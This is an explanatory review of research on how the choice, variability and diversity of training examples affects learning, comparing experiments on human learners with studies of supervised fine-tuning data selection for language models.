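Beginners often classify problems by their subject matter instead of by the method they need. For example, three questions about plants can each need a different method. A t test, which compares two averages, can check whether basil plants grow taller on average in clay pots than in plastic ones. A chi-square test, which compares counts in categories, can check whether a plant in a clay pot is more likely to survive the winter. A correlation, which measures how closely two quantities vary together, can check whether plants that get more hours of sun grow taller. A student who saw plants only in t-test problems might use a t test whenever a problem mentioned plants.

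Atkinson and colleagues describe experiments from 1996 in which Quilici and Mayer tested whether the choice of examples could encourage or prevent this mistake. Two groups of students studied three examples of each of these statistical methods. In the surface-emphasising set, all the examples of one method had very similar cover stories. In the structure-emphasising set, each method appeared with several different stories, and the same stories appeared with every method. A third group saw no examples.

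The students then sorted new problems into categories. Those who had studied the structure-emphasising set sorted by method more often than the other two groups of students, which did not differ significantly from each other. The surface-emphasising examples therefore did not detectably help students recognise the method. In a second experiment with two methods, students chose the correct test for new problems more often after studying structure-emphasising examples.

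This design varies the stories within each method and repeats the same stories across methods, so that students can't tell the methods apart by topic. They could do so if, for example, the t-test examples were about plants, sleep and traffic while the correlation examples were about wages, rainfall and football. The theoretical teaching set for rules with several features similarly varied the irrelevant features while isolating the relevant ones.

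In 1989, Ross suggested starting with the opposite arrangement, in which examples of the same type have similar stories. This could help novices recognise which method to use, and teachers could then gradually remove the support. Quilici and Mayer's results count against using only such examples, but their experiments did not include a gradual transition.

Providing more examples may not be enough. In *Promoting Categorization of Statistics Word Problems Through Practice with Feedback and Examples (2026)*, 192 university students practised sorting problems by the same three methods. They had zero, one or three examples of each, with or without feedback explaining the right answer. Feedback improved their later sorting, but examples did not. This experiment varied the number of examples, whereas Quilici and Mayer varied how the stories were matched to the methods, so the results are compatible.

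### Learners who explain examples to themselves

Worked examples often leave out the reason for a step. In 1989 Chi and colleagues studied how college students with no background in physics used such examples. Atkinson and colleagues report that some students stopped at an unexplained step and worked out a justification for it, which Chi and colleagues called self-explanation. The students who later solved problems more successfully had produced more self-explanations, including more about the problems' underlying structure. They also judged their own understanding more accurately. While solving problems, they looked back at the examples less often and for more specific information.

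That study could not show that self-explanation caused the better results, because students who are good at physics may also be more inclined to explain things to themselves. Later experiments tried to induce self-explanation. In 1998 Renkl and colleagues gave some students about 15 minutes of training, with a demonstration and coached practice, before they studied examples about compound interest. These students explained about two standard deviations more than students trained to think aloud, and did better on transfer problems.

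The benefit of self-explanation depends on the material and the method. Nathan and colleagues found in 1994 that training in self-explanation helped with algebra story problems but not with solving equations for an unknown, possibly because a routine procedure leaves little to explain. In one experiment by Renkl, telling students that they would have to teach the material seemed to hamper their learning, partly by making them more stressed. In another, students who explained examples to a partner tended to do worse than the partners who listened.

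The smaller effects that Barbieri and colleagues found in studies with self-explanation prompts therefore need not contradict the training experiments. Prompting students to explain a step doesn't teach them how to explain it well, and it takes time and attention away from the example. On this evidence, a short course in self-explanation is likely to help more than adding "explain this step" to every example.

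SFT has no stage where the model justifies a step that the demonstration leaves out. A developer can write the reasons into the response, but the model is then learning from someone else's explanation. Chi's results don't show whether that would have the same benefit.

### Which findings could apply to a language model

Many of these experiments assigned learners at random and measured transfer, so they can be good evidence of what causes people to learn. Whether a finding is likely to apply to a language model depends on what caused it, and working-memory limits have no established counterpart in SFT. The training software supplies every token of the response, so the model doesn't have to search for a solution during training. A model may use information poorly when it is scattered through a long prompt, but that doesn't show that a split layout would interfere with SFT as it does with a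 student's learning. The worked-example effect also comes from comparing studying solutions with attempting problems, so it is more relevant to the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score, than to the choice among demonstrations.

Part of the expertise reversal effect has a plausible counterpart in language models, though for a different reason. A model gives each candidate for the next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. If p is the probability of the demonstrated token, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's raw score is p − 1. When p is 0.2, the slope is −0.8, but when p is 0.99, it is only −0.01. Training on a response that the model already predicts almost perfectly therefore changes the model very little. This would explain why an easy demonstration loses its value for a more capable model,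 but not why it would do harm.

Quilici and Mayer's result is the most likely to carry over to models, because the reasoning behind it does not depend on memory limits. Suppose every short response in a training set answers a question about houseplants, and every long one answers a question about tax. The model could reduce its loss by learning to match length to topic, even if the developer wanted length to depend on how much the user needed to know. If the training set instead paired simple questions with short responses and complicated questions with long ones on both topics, topic would no longer predict length.

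## Experiments on people: how much the examples in a set should vary

Quilici and Mayer's two groups both studied three examples of each method and differed only in which stories were paired with which methods. Other experimenters have changed how much the examples differ from one another, which is called variability in research on people. Six geometry problems that differ only in their numbers have low variability, which increases if the form of the question also changes.

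### Varied problems, with and without solutions

In 1994 Paas and van Merriënboer divided 60 technical students into four groups of 15 and gave them six geometry problems to practise on. Two groups studied worked solutions, and the other two had to solve the problems themselves. Within each pair, one group had low-variability problems and the other had high-variability ones. All four groups then took a transfer test.

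| Practice | Low variability | High variability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 47.8% | 62.2% | +14.4 |
| Conventional problems | 28.9% | 27.8% | −1.1 |

Variability helped the students who studied solutions and made almost no difference to those who had to find their own. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on another. Here the interaction is 15.5 percentage points, the difference between the two effects. The F statistic compares the interaction with the ordinary variation among students in the same group. Paas and van Merriënboer obtained F = 4.26, which is above the threshold of about 4.01 for significance at the 5% level with 60 students in four groups.

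The result narrowly passed that threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the interaction, calculated from the F statistic, runs from about half a point to about 30 points, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. Groups of 15 are too small to narrow that range much.

A possible explanation from cognitive load theory is that comparing varied problems takes mental effort, and students have more to spare when they aren't also searching for a solution. If the interaction is real, it is a reason to vary the demonstrations in SFT, which always supplies the solution.

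### Later tests and the role of prior knowledge

*The variability effect in high and low guidance instruction* (Likourezos and Kalyuga, 2019) used the same design with 68 adults on a university preparation course, in four groups of 17. The topic was quadratic functions, which the course had not yet covered. One low-variability task was to find f(0), f(−2) and f(a), given f(x) = 4x + 8. Its high-variability counterpart was to find g(−3x), g(¼) and g(a + 5), given g(x) = 5 − 2x.

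The study found no significant effect of variability. With worked examples, the transfer scores were 33.9% for high variability and 31.7% for low. Without them, the scores were 30.8% for high variability and 47.1% for low, so the highest score came from students who solved a uniform set of problems on their own.

This doesn't refute the 1994 result. The two worked-example groups differed by 2.3 points, but scores within each group varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −17 to +22, which includes the earlier gain of 14.4. An instructor had also solved problems on the board for everyone beforehand, so even the students without worked examples had seen some solutions.

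The tasks also differ in difficulty as well as variety. Finding f(0) takes simple arithmetic, while finding g(a + 5) requires substituting one expression into another and simplifying the result. On a nine-point scale, students rated the high-variability tasks as harder both with worked examples (3.65 against 1.76) and without them (6.82 against 6.06). Likourezos and Kalyuga take these ratings as a sign that variety adds mental load, but harder algebra would have produced the same pattern.

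The same researchers, with Sweller, published two more experiments that year. In one, with 103 adults preparing for university, high variability led to better test results whether or not the students had worked examples. This supports a benefit from variability, but not the interaction Paas and van Merriënboer had found. In the other, with 56 people, more experienced learners gained more from high variability, while novices gained more from low variability.

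The researchers explain the reversal by saying that the difficulty of a varied set depends on what the learner already knows. Someone fluent in function notation can read g(a + 5) as a single instruction. A beginner has to keep track of the letters, the brackets and the plus sign separately, and has little attention left for what this task has in common with the last one. That suggests starting beginners on uniform material and adding variety as they improve. This advice is sensible, but the evidence for the reversal in this experiment comes from an average of only 14 people per combination of experience and variability.

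### Four kinds of variability

*How variability shapes learning and generalization* (Raviv, Lupyan and Green, 2022) reviews over 150 studies from areas that include language, sport, vision and education. It concludes that more variable input tends to make initial learning harder but eventually leads to "more general and robust performance", an idea that has turned up in many fields under more than ten names. For example, a tennis player who practises serving from several spots will improve more slowly than one who always serves from the same spot to the same target, but will probably serve better in a match.

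Raviv and colleagues separate four things that researchers have called variability. Applied to a set of demonstrations about houseplants, they might look like this:

| Kind | What changes | Houseplant example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerosity | How many different examples there are | 500 questions instead of 50 |
| Heterogeneity | How much the examples differ | Cacti, ferns and orchids instead of basil alone |
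| Contextual diversity | The situations in which the examples occur | A quick chat, a formal email, a school project |
| Scheduling | The order and spacing of practice | Watering questions mixed with pruning questions or kept apart |

According to *The role of variability* (Raviv, Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2022), no study had directly compared the four kinds of variability, so nobody knew which was most effective. Many experiments also change more than one kind at once. In *The Transfer of Object Learning after Training with Multiple Exemplars*, people trained over several days to recognise everyday objects, using either one picture of each object or four. Training with four pictures led to more transfer to new pictures of the same objects, but it increased both the number and the variety of examples, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

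The review gives three reasons why variability might help. It may show the learner which features of a task matter. A varied set may also represent the world better because it includes unusual cases. For example, a child who has met only Chihuahuas will struggle to learn what a dog is. Finally, varied practice may force people to reconstruct what they have learned instead of repeating it from recent memory. The first two reasons concern the information in the examples and could apply to any learner, but the third depends on how human memory works.

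### Why irrelevant features should vary

Colour helps people tell lemons from limes, but not cars from trucks. Someone who had seen only red cars and blue trucks could not know that colour doesn't separate the two. They would learn this by seeing both vehicles in several colours.

A short calculation shows how quickly variety removes false leads. Suppose the right length for a reply depends on one feature of the request, and 20 other features are irrelevant, such as whether the user mentions the weather. Each irrelevant feature is present in half of all requests, at random. The chance that a given one matches the pattern of long and short replies perfectly across n examples, in either direction, is

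2 × (½)ⁿ

With five examples, each irrelevant feature has a 1/16 chance of looking like a perfect predictor of length, so on average 1.25 of the 20 will. With ten examples, the average falls to 0.04. This calculation assumes that the features vary independently from one example to the next. If the last five examples are near copies of the first five, they rule out none of the remaining features, and the average stays at 1.25.

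Pelzl (2025), in *High variability orthographic training*, tested this by varying the typeface, a feature people rarely notice. He taught 24 Chinese characters to 190 American undergraduates who knew no Chinese. Each student saw every character six times with its English meaning. Half the students saw a single typeface throughout, and the others saw three, which changed between rounds. In a second phase, students practised telling each character apart from a lookalike.

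The students then picked out the characters in both a familiar typeface and a new one. Those who had trained on one typeface responded faster when it appeared again but much more slowly when the typeface was new. Training on three typefaces carried over better to the new one. Both groups had learned the meanings from the same number of presentations, so extra practice can't explain the advantage. Pelzl describes the effects as "small but clear".

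Chinese characters also show why a learner needs this variety. A gap between the two strokes turns 入 ("enter") into 八 ("eight"), but the gaps inside 瓜 ("melon") differ between typefaces without changing the meaning. A student who had seen only one typeface could not tell which gaps matter.

Machine learning developers use the same idea. When they train a network to recognise foxes, they often rotate, recolour or partly hide the pictures, which slows early learning but improves recognition of new pictures. A figure by Raviv on Newswise uses this practice to illustrate the principle.

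However, varying an irrelevant feature does not always help. *Task-Irrelevant Phase but not Contrast Variability Unlocks Generalization in Visual Perceptual Learning* reports that varying a pattern's phase (roughly, the position of its light and dark parts) during training on a visual task helped people carry the skill over to other places in the visual field, but varying its contrast did not. The study had a small sample and tried a narrow range of each feature, so the difference may not be general. In speech, influential experiments from the early 1990s suggested that hearing several speakers helped Japanese learners of English distinguish "l" from "r" in new words and voices, but Pelzl notes that a 2022 study with ample statistical power failed to replicate them.

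### Dot patterns: the classic result and its reversal

Experiments on category learning raise a more serious objection to variety. In 1968 Posner and Keele introduced a method that researchers still use. They took a pattern of dots, the prototype, and made distorted versions by moving each dot a random distance. Participants learned which distorted versions of several prototypes belonged together, without seeing the prototypes. They then classified new patterns. Diamond (2018) points out in *On the acquisition of pattern encoding skills* that outside knowledge doesn't help in telling the categories apart, because the patterns are random.

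Posner and Keele found that people who had learned more variable patterns were better at classifying highly distorted new ones, according to the abstract supplied with Psychology Software Tools' version of the experiment. This was standard evidence for varied training for decades, but the classic procedure let people practise until they reached a set accuracy. More distorted patterns take longer to learn, so the group with varied examples could also get more practice.

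Hu and Nosofsky removed that difference in 2024. They gave 304 students exactly 270 practice trials each, with feedback after every response. There were three categories, so guessing would be right a third of the time, and every trial showed a new pattern. One group trained on slightly distorted patterns, one on moderately distorted patterns, one on highly distorted patterns and one on a mixture. Gorman (2024), in *Combined Experiments*, gives the average accuracy on the test that followed:

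| Training patterns | Prototypes | New, low distortion | New, medium distortion | New, high distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low distortion | 93% | 87% | 77% | 64% |
| Medium distortion | 79% | 75% | 69% | 63% |
| Mixed | 81% | 76% | 70% | 59% |
| High distortion | 64% | 64% | 59% | 51% |

Students who trained on slightly distorted patterns did best on every type of item, although they led the medium group by only one point on highly distorted items. The most surprising result is in the last column, where students in the high-distortion group, who had practised on patterns this distorted, scored 13 points lower than students who had never practised on anything like them. The standard errors are about two points, so this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In an unpublished pilot study with 146 students, which repeated 27 training patterns in every block, the four groups ranked in the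 same order on highly distorted items, with 53% for low-distortion training and 40% for high.

An earlier experiment by Hu and Nosofsky, from 2022, isolated the effect of the number of different examples. They gave 89 students 225 practice trials each. One group saw the same 15 patterns in all 15 blocks, while the other saw 15 new ones in each block. Accuracy on highly distorted new patterns was 73% for the first group and 72% for the second. On moderately distorted patterns it was 82% for both. With the total amount of practice and the degree of distortion held constant, seeing 15 times as many different examples made no detectable difference.

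### Cartoon animals: the case for typical examples

Bowman and Zeithamova had reached a similar conclusion with different materials. They studied how generalisation depends on the number of training examples and on their coherence, meaning how close the examples are to the average of their category. After *Training Set Coherence and Set Size Effects on Concept Generalization and Recognition* (2020), they ran two more experiments that combined different set sizes with different levels of coherence. More coherent sets led to better generalisation, even to the new items furthest from the category average, and the number of examples had little effect.

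These experiments belong to a line of research that uses cartoon animals. In *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, for example, the animals differ in eight features, each with two forms, such as a long or short neck and a straight or curled tail. The prototypes of categories A and B differ in every feature. Each animal belongs to the category whose prototype it shares more features with, and animals halfway between the two are left out. A member of either category can therefore differ from its prototype in up to three features.

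Coherence may help because it lets a learner identify the typical features of these animals from fewer examples. If every training example of A differs from the prototype in one randomly chosen feature, each feature has its typical form in 7/8 of the examples, or 87.5%. If every example differs in three features, the figure falls to 62.5%. A learner that sees five examples of A and takes the more common form of each feature as typical will be right about a given feature 98% of the time with the coherent set, but only 72% of the time with the less coherent one. It would need about 25 of the less coherent examples to reach 90%.

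People seem to have similar trouble with low-coherence examples. In one of Bowman and Zeithamova's two later experiments, fewer people formed a general idea of the category after low-coherence training, unless the training lasted longer. In the other, nearly half the participants performed at chance after low-coherence training and showed no identifiable strategy. *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task* reports that less coherent sets in Bowman and Zeithamova's work led people to rely more on memories of individual examples.

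### What might reconcile the findings

Differences in the amount of practice explain part of the conflict. A varied set that takes longer to learn may still produce broader knowledge if the learner gets the extra time, as Raviv and colleagues would predict. If the number of trials is fixed, the test may come before the benefit appears. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pelzl's students benefited from varied typefaces without any extra presentations.

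The other likely reason is that these experiments varied different things under the same label, "high variability". Changing the typeface leaves the features that identify a character mostly intact. Moving the dots at random, or replacing an animal's typical features with those of the other category, makes the examples more varied but also corrupts the information that defines the category, so each example is a weaker clue to what the learner is supposed to find.

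Typical examples may also be enough only when a category has a single centre, as the cartoon animals and the random distortions of one pattern do. Hu and Nosofsky suggest that varied training might still help people learn more complex categories. A good reply to a complaint and a good reply to a request for code have no useful average, so a set of demonstrations clustered around one typical case would leave out whole kinds of request.

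Varied practice can also seem to help only because some of the training examples are similar to the test. Someone who practises at several distances is more likely to have practised near the distance used in the test. Gorman and Goldstone (2022), in *An instance-based model account of the benefits of varied practice*, argue that much earlier research neglected this possibility. They tried to account for it in their own experiment, which trained people to launch a projectile under constant or varied conditions.

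None of this supports training on identical examples. The low-distortion group in Hu and Nosofsky's experiment still saw 270 different patterns, and Pelzl sums up the research on simple categories as favouring "less (but not no)" variability. For someone choosing demonstrations, distinguishing relevant from irrelevant variation is probably more useful than a single measure of diversity. If the aim is to teach a model to answer first and explain afterwards, varying the topic and wording of the requests resembles Pelzl's change of typeface, while including many responses that don't give the answer until the third paragraph is closer to moving the dots.

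## Experiments on models: diversity and coverage

The experiments on people suggest varying the irrelevant features of a set of examples while keeping the relevant ones clear. An influential early training set for language models, from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), had a similar design. Its 1,000 demonstrations paired widely varied prompts with responses in the consistent style of a helpful assistant.

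### LIMA and what became of its conclusion

Of the 1,000 demonstrations, 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 and took the last 50 from a collection of language tasks. They used the set to fine-tune a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights. Human raters compared its answers with GPT-4's on 300 test prompts and judged them at least as good in 43% of cases. The raters also tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 demonstrations.

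Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment training only teaches it which format to use when responding to people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a small set of demonstrations should be enough to teach that format.

To find out why the set worked, they trained a smaller LLaMA model on other sets and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 varied Stack Exchange questions led to significantly higher ratings than training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the rating by half a point, but using up to 16 times as many filtered examples did not raise it further.

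The diversity result is weaker than it looks because, as the researchers acknowledge, the two websites differ in more than the variety of their questions. In the set of 1,000 examples, wikiHow responses averaged 1,811 tokens, compared with about 525 for Stack Exchange. The quality filter also removed short answers, very long ones and those written in the first person, so the half-point difference it made may partly reflect length and style.

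Later work found that the plateau depended on the test. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and another on 1,000 school maths problems. On new maths problems, the first copy got 14.7% right and the second 46.5%. But a judge model preferred the first copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24%. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 task-specific examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew.

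Some recent evidence is more favourable to the hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how much information it takes to adapt a pretrained model to a task. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised OLMo3-32B's accuracy on the same school maths test to 72.2%, while none of the unadapted models scored above 29.6%. This is compatible with the less favourable results, because a strong model may need very little information to show an ability it already has, but 1,000 general demonstrations won't necessarily supply the right information for every task.

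### Does generalisation appear past a threshold?

To isolate the effect of diversity, researchers need a task in which they can vary the instructions and nothing else. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) uses string rewriting. The instruction is a rule such as "ss → t", and the input is a string such as "glasses". The model has to replace the first match, which gives "glates".

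In one experiment, small models were trained from scratch on a million examples each. The examples showed rules applied to strings, and models that saw fewer rules saw each one applied to more strings. All the models were then tested on rules they had not seen. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised, even with thousands of examples of each rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples of each. Generalisation appeared abruptly at around 400 rules.

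The kinds of rules mattered as well as their number. In one experiment, the training rules used only strings with repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated patterns (abcabc) or mirrored patterns. Models trained on just one of these forms, or on repeated letters and repeated patterns together, scored zero on less restricted rules. Models trained on all three forms generalised if they had seen more than 500 rules.

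In another experiment, the researchers varied how many times the string to be replaced occurred in the input. They then tested the models on inputs with anywhere from 1 to 20 occurrences:

| Occurrences in each training input | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 71% | 88% |
| 20 | 7% | 28% | 73% |
| A mixture of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 62% | 94% | 94% |

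A model trained on 500 rules with varied inputs achieved most of the performance of one trained on 2,000 rules with uniform inputs. The threshold number of instructions therefore depends on how varied the inputs are, even for this simple task.

Real training sets usually contain many examples of common requests and few of rare ones. When Zhang and colleagues made the number of examples per rule very uneven, models trained on 1,000 rules got much worse, because many of the rules had almost disappeared from the data. Models trained on 10,000 or more rules got only slightly worse.

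Pretrained models may not have a threshold in the same range, since they have already seen many kinds of instruction. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared training sets of long maths solutions, ranging from 500 problems with 128 attempted solutions each to 16,000 problems with four each. After the researchers removed incorrect solutions, four pretrained models scored about the same on five maths tests whichever set they had trained on.

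This is consistent with the string-rewriting result, because the comparison used only maths problems and no set smaller than 500. The models had to learn a way of reasoning that works for many problems, and 500 problems were apparently enough to show it. An assistant has to learn many different behaviours, most of which 500 maths problems would not demonstrate.

### Mixing in other kinds of request

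In a follow-up, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, tested diversity with ordinary training data. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraInteract, a set of maths, coding and logic problems, and then replaced half of it with more general requests. IFEval measured how well each model followed checkable instructions:

| Training set | Examples | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| UltraInteract only | 20,000 | 25.3 |
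| UltraInteract only | 80,000 | 24.7 |
| Half UltraInteract, half Alpaca | 20,000 | 36.4 |
| Half UltraInteract, half OpenOrca | 20,000 | 43.9 |

Using four times as many maths problems made no real difference to the IFEval score, while replacing half of them with examples from Alpaca and OpenOrca raised it by 11 to 19 points. However, those examples are closer than maths problems to what IFEval tests, so the score could have improved because the training set was more relevant rather than more varied. A set made up entirely of general requests might have done even better.

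Their coding experiment partly answers this objection, since general requests are less relevant to a coding test than coding problems are. A model trained on 20,000 coding examples averaged 64.2% on four coding tests. When the researchers replaced 2,000 of those examples with Alpaca's general requests, the average rose to 67.1%, slightly above the 66.4% of a model trained on 75,000 coding examples. Replacing 5,000 brought the average back down to 64.5%, so in this case a small share of general requests helped, but a larger share displaced too many coding examples.

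### Ways to measure diversity

Most measures of diversity start from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so researchers can measure the distances between examples, or sort the examples into clusters and check how evenly a set is spread across them. They can also have a language model tag each request by topic and task, and count the different tags. The simplest measures use only vocabulary.

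In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) compared 11 existing diversity measures and a new one, NovelSum. They used various selection methods to build 53 training sets of 10,000 examples, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each, and scored the results on AlpacaEval and MT-bench, another test that relies on a judge model. They then repeated this with Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 sets. Each figure below is the average of the Pearson (value-based) and Spearman (rank-based) correlation coefficients.

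| Measure | What it captures | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | Share of words that are distinct | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| vocd-D | Vocabulary, adjusted for text length | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Facility location | Closeness of the pool to the chosen examples | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Partition entropy | Evenness across clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Log determinant distance | Volume the embeddings span | 0.68 | 0.60 |
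| Nearest-neighbour distance | Distance to the most similar example | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Summed cosine distance | Differences in direction between all pairs | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Summed Euclidean distance | Straight-line distances between all pairs | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Vendi score | Effective number of distinct examples | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Cluster inertia | Spread around cluster centres | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Radius | Spread around the overall centre | 0.84 | 0.48 |
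| NovelSum | Distances weighted by closeness and density | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Vocabulary diversity predicts performance poorly, since nearly all the sets used a wide range of words. Measures based on distance or clusters predict it better, but the accuracy of some depends heavily on the model. Facility location, a measure of coverage, correlates well with performance for Llama but hardly at all for Qwen.

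NovelSum adds up a novelty score for every example x in the set:

novelty(x) = Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ) · √densityⱼ · distance(x, xⱼ)

Other examples are ranked from nearest (rank 1) to farthest, so close neighbours count most. Density is higher in parts of the pool such as maths and code, where two examples with similar embeddings can still teach different things.

If we ignore density, an example with three neighbours, all at a distance of 0.6, has a novelty of 0.6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or 1.1. Replacing one neighbour with an exact copy of the example lowers the novelty to 0.6 × (1/2 + 1/3), or 0.5. The sum of the distances would fall by only a third, from 1.8 to 1.2, which understates how redundant the example has become. The nearest-neighbour distance would fall to zero, which would imply that the example adds nothing.

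The correlation of 0.97 probably overstates how well NovelSum would work elsewhere. Yang and colleagues designed it after studying where the other measures failed on the Llama results, so the Qwen figure of 0.90 is the better test. Some of the sets were also full of duplicates, and others came from different sources, such as Alpaca and Dolly, whose responses have different authors and styles. Extreme cases like these can produce a high correlation even if a measure can't separate two ordinary sets. With Qwen, for example, one selection method had a slightly lower NovelSum than random selection but led to clearly better performance.

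Choosing examples to maximise NovelSum is a more direct test. The resulting Llama model scored 78.1% on AlpacaEval, compared with 75.5% for random selection, averaged over three runs. The improvement is useful but small, given how strong the correlation was.

### Topics, tags and words

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, removed differences in authorship by having one model write new responses to all 117,000 prompts in their pool. They built sets of fixed size, ranging from the least diverse to the most diverse possible, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each. A judge compared the models' answers to prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

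With 10,000 examples, going from the least to the most varied topics raised the fitted score by about 2.4 points, where 50 means equal to a model trained on a random set. The same change in tags, which describe features such as intent as well as subject, raised it by 4.9 points. Both effects were smaller with 30,000 examples. These figures come from straight lines fitted to about seven levels of diversity. They show no abrupt change like the one seen in string rewriting, though a straight-line fit could hide one.

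Varying the words in the responses had the largest effect, raising the score by 5.4 points with 10,000 examples and 10.1 with 30,000, while varying the words in the prompts lowered it. Li and colleagues point out that SFT trains on the response tokens, so variety there affects the loss directly. However, responses with more distinct words may also be longer or more detailed, and judges often score such responses higher. The same model also wrote the training responses and judged the results, although its judgments agreed closely with GPT-4 Turbo's.

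Other diversity measures have given similar results in maths. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.973 between diversity and test accuracy, but from only seven synthetic sets, which also differed in how much of the original training data was used to make them. *Prismatic Synthesis* (2025) compares examples by their gradients, the directions in which training on them would change a model's weights. Across five sets of 10,000 maths examples, greater diversity on this measure correlated with better out-of-distribution performance in three models.

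### Average answers and worst answers

A more diverse set can contain worse examples, because a developer who wants to cover an unusual topic may have to accept a mediocre response. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, studied this trade-off with a method called QDIT. It builds a training set one example at a time, each time adding the example with the highest value of

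(1 − α) · gain in diversity + α · quality

The method measures diversity with a facility location function, which finds each pool example's similarity to the most similar example chosen so far and adds up those similarities. Quality scores come from a language model or from a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences. The weight α sets the balance between the two, from diversity alone at α = 0 to quality alone at α = 1.

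The researchers selected subsets from five datasets and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on each. They rated the answers with a reward model, and also had a judge compare them with those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. Compared with selecting for quality alone, QDIT changed the scores as follows, averaged over the five datasets:

| Test prompts | Reward model's score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| All | +1.5% | +4.2% |
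| Worst-scoring 10% | +5.2% | +6.3% |
| Best-scoring 10% | −0.4% | +8.0% |

Bukharin and colleagues conclude that diversity mainly improves average and worst-case answers and has little effect on the best ones. The reward model's scores fit that conclusion, but the judge's scores don't, since they improved at least as much on the best-scoring prompts. Both sets of scores improved on the worst prompts, so that finding is safer. By the judge's scores, selecting for quality alone also did worse than random selection on the worst prompts in two of the five datasets.

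This is probably because a diverse set contains similar demonstrations for more kinds of request. In one of their examples, a user asks for help making a short video. The QDIT set contained a similar request and the quality-only set did not. The model trained on the QDIT set gave useful suggestions, while the other only repeated the user's requirements. Some of the benefit may therefore come from resemblance to the test prompts, a possibility that Gorman and Goldstone raised about varied practice in people.

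Diversity did not replace quality. The best results usually came with α between 0.5 and 0.9, and performance dropped sharply at 0.1.

### Coverage and the random baseline

A random subset usually has good coverage, which may explain why random baselines are hard to beat. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested this idea against five scores for choosing difficult examples: perplexity, the model's average confidence in the right answer during training, how much that confidence varied, how much the gradients varied, and how little the question helped the model predict the answer.

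They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on between 1% and 75% of three multiple-choice datasets about everyday situations and common sense. No difficulty score was reliably better than random selection, which was often the best method. (An earlier version of *Rethinking Data Selection* put it more strongly and said that difficulty scores always fell behind.)

To measure coverage, Pandia and colleagues sorted each pool into clusters using the model's own embeddings. They then compared the share of examples in each cluster for the pool, P, and for the subset, Q, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

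JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M), summed over the clusters. A value of zero means that the subset has the same proportions as the pool, and higher values mean worse coverage.

Suppose half the pool is about houseplants and half about lawns, and the subset contains only houseplants. Then P = (½, ½), Q = (1, 0) and M = (¾, ¼), so

KL(P‖M) = ½ log₂(⅔) + ½ log₂(2) ≈ 0.208

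KL(Q‖M) = log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415

JSD ≈ (0.208 + 0.415)/2 ≈ 0.31 bits

A subset with equal numbers of houseplant and lawn questions has a divergence of zero. A subset with three houseplant questions for every lawn question has a divergence of only about 0.05 bits, so leaving a cluster out raises the divergence much more than representing it unevenly.

Random subsets had the lowest divergence in every comparison. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so accuracy tended to be lower when coverage was worse. But these correlations combine subsets of different sizes. A subset containing 75% of the pool can't differ much from it, and also gives the model far more to learn from than a 1% subset. Size alone would therefore produce some of the correlation, and Pandia and colleagues say they haven't established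 causation.

They also tried selecting for coverage directly, by grouping the data into as many clusters as they wanted examples and picking one at random from each. On the multiple-choice datasets this did about as well as random selection, as expected if random subsets already cover a narrow pool. Picking the highest-perplexity example from each cluster didn't help, although the value of difficult examples may depend on the amount of data.

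Coverage can matter more when the pool of examples is broader. The researchers repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 7B on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a public training mixture that spans many domains. The tests were MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), BBH (reasoning problems) and HumanEval (short programs).

| Test | Full 50,000 | 5%, random | 5%, coverage | 25%, random | 25%, coverage |
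|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.2 | 61.2 | 62.6 | 61.7 | 62.6 |
| BBH | 48.5 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 48.4 |
| HumanEval | 45.9 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

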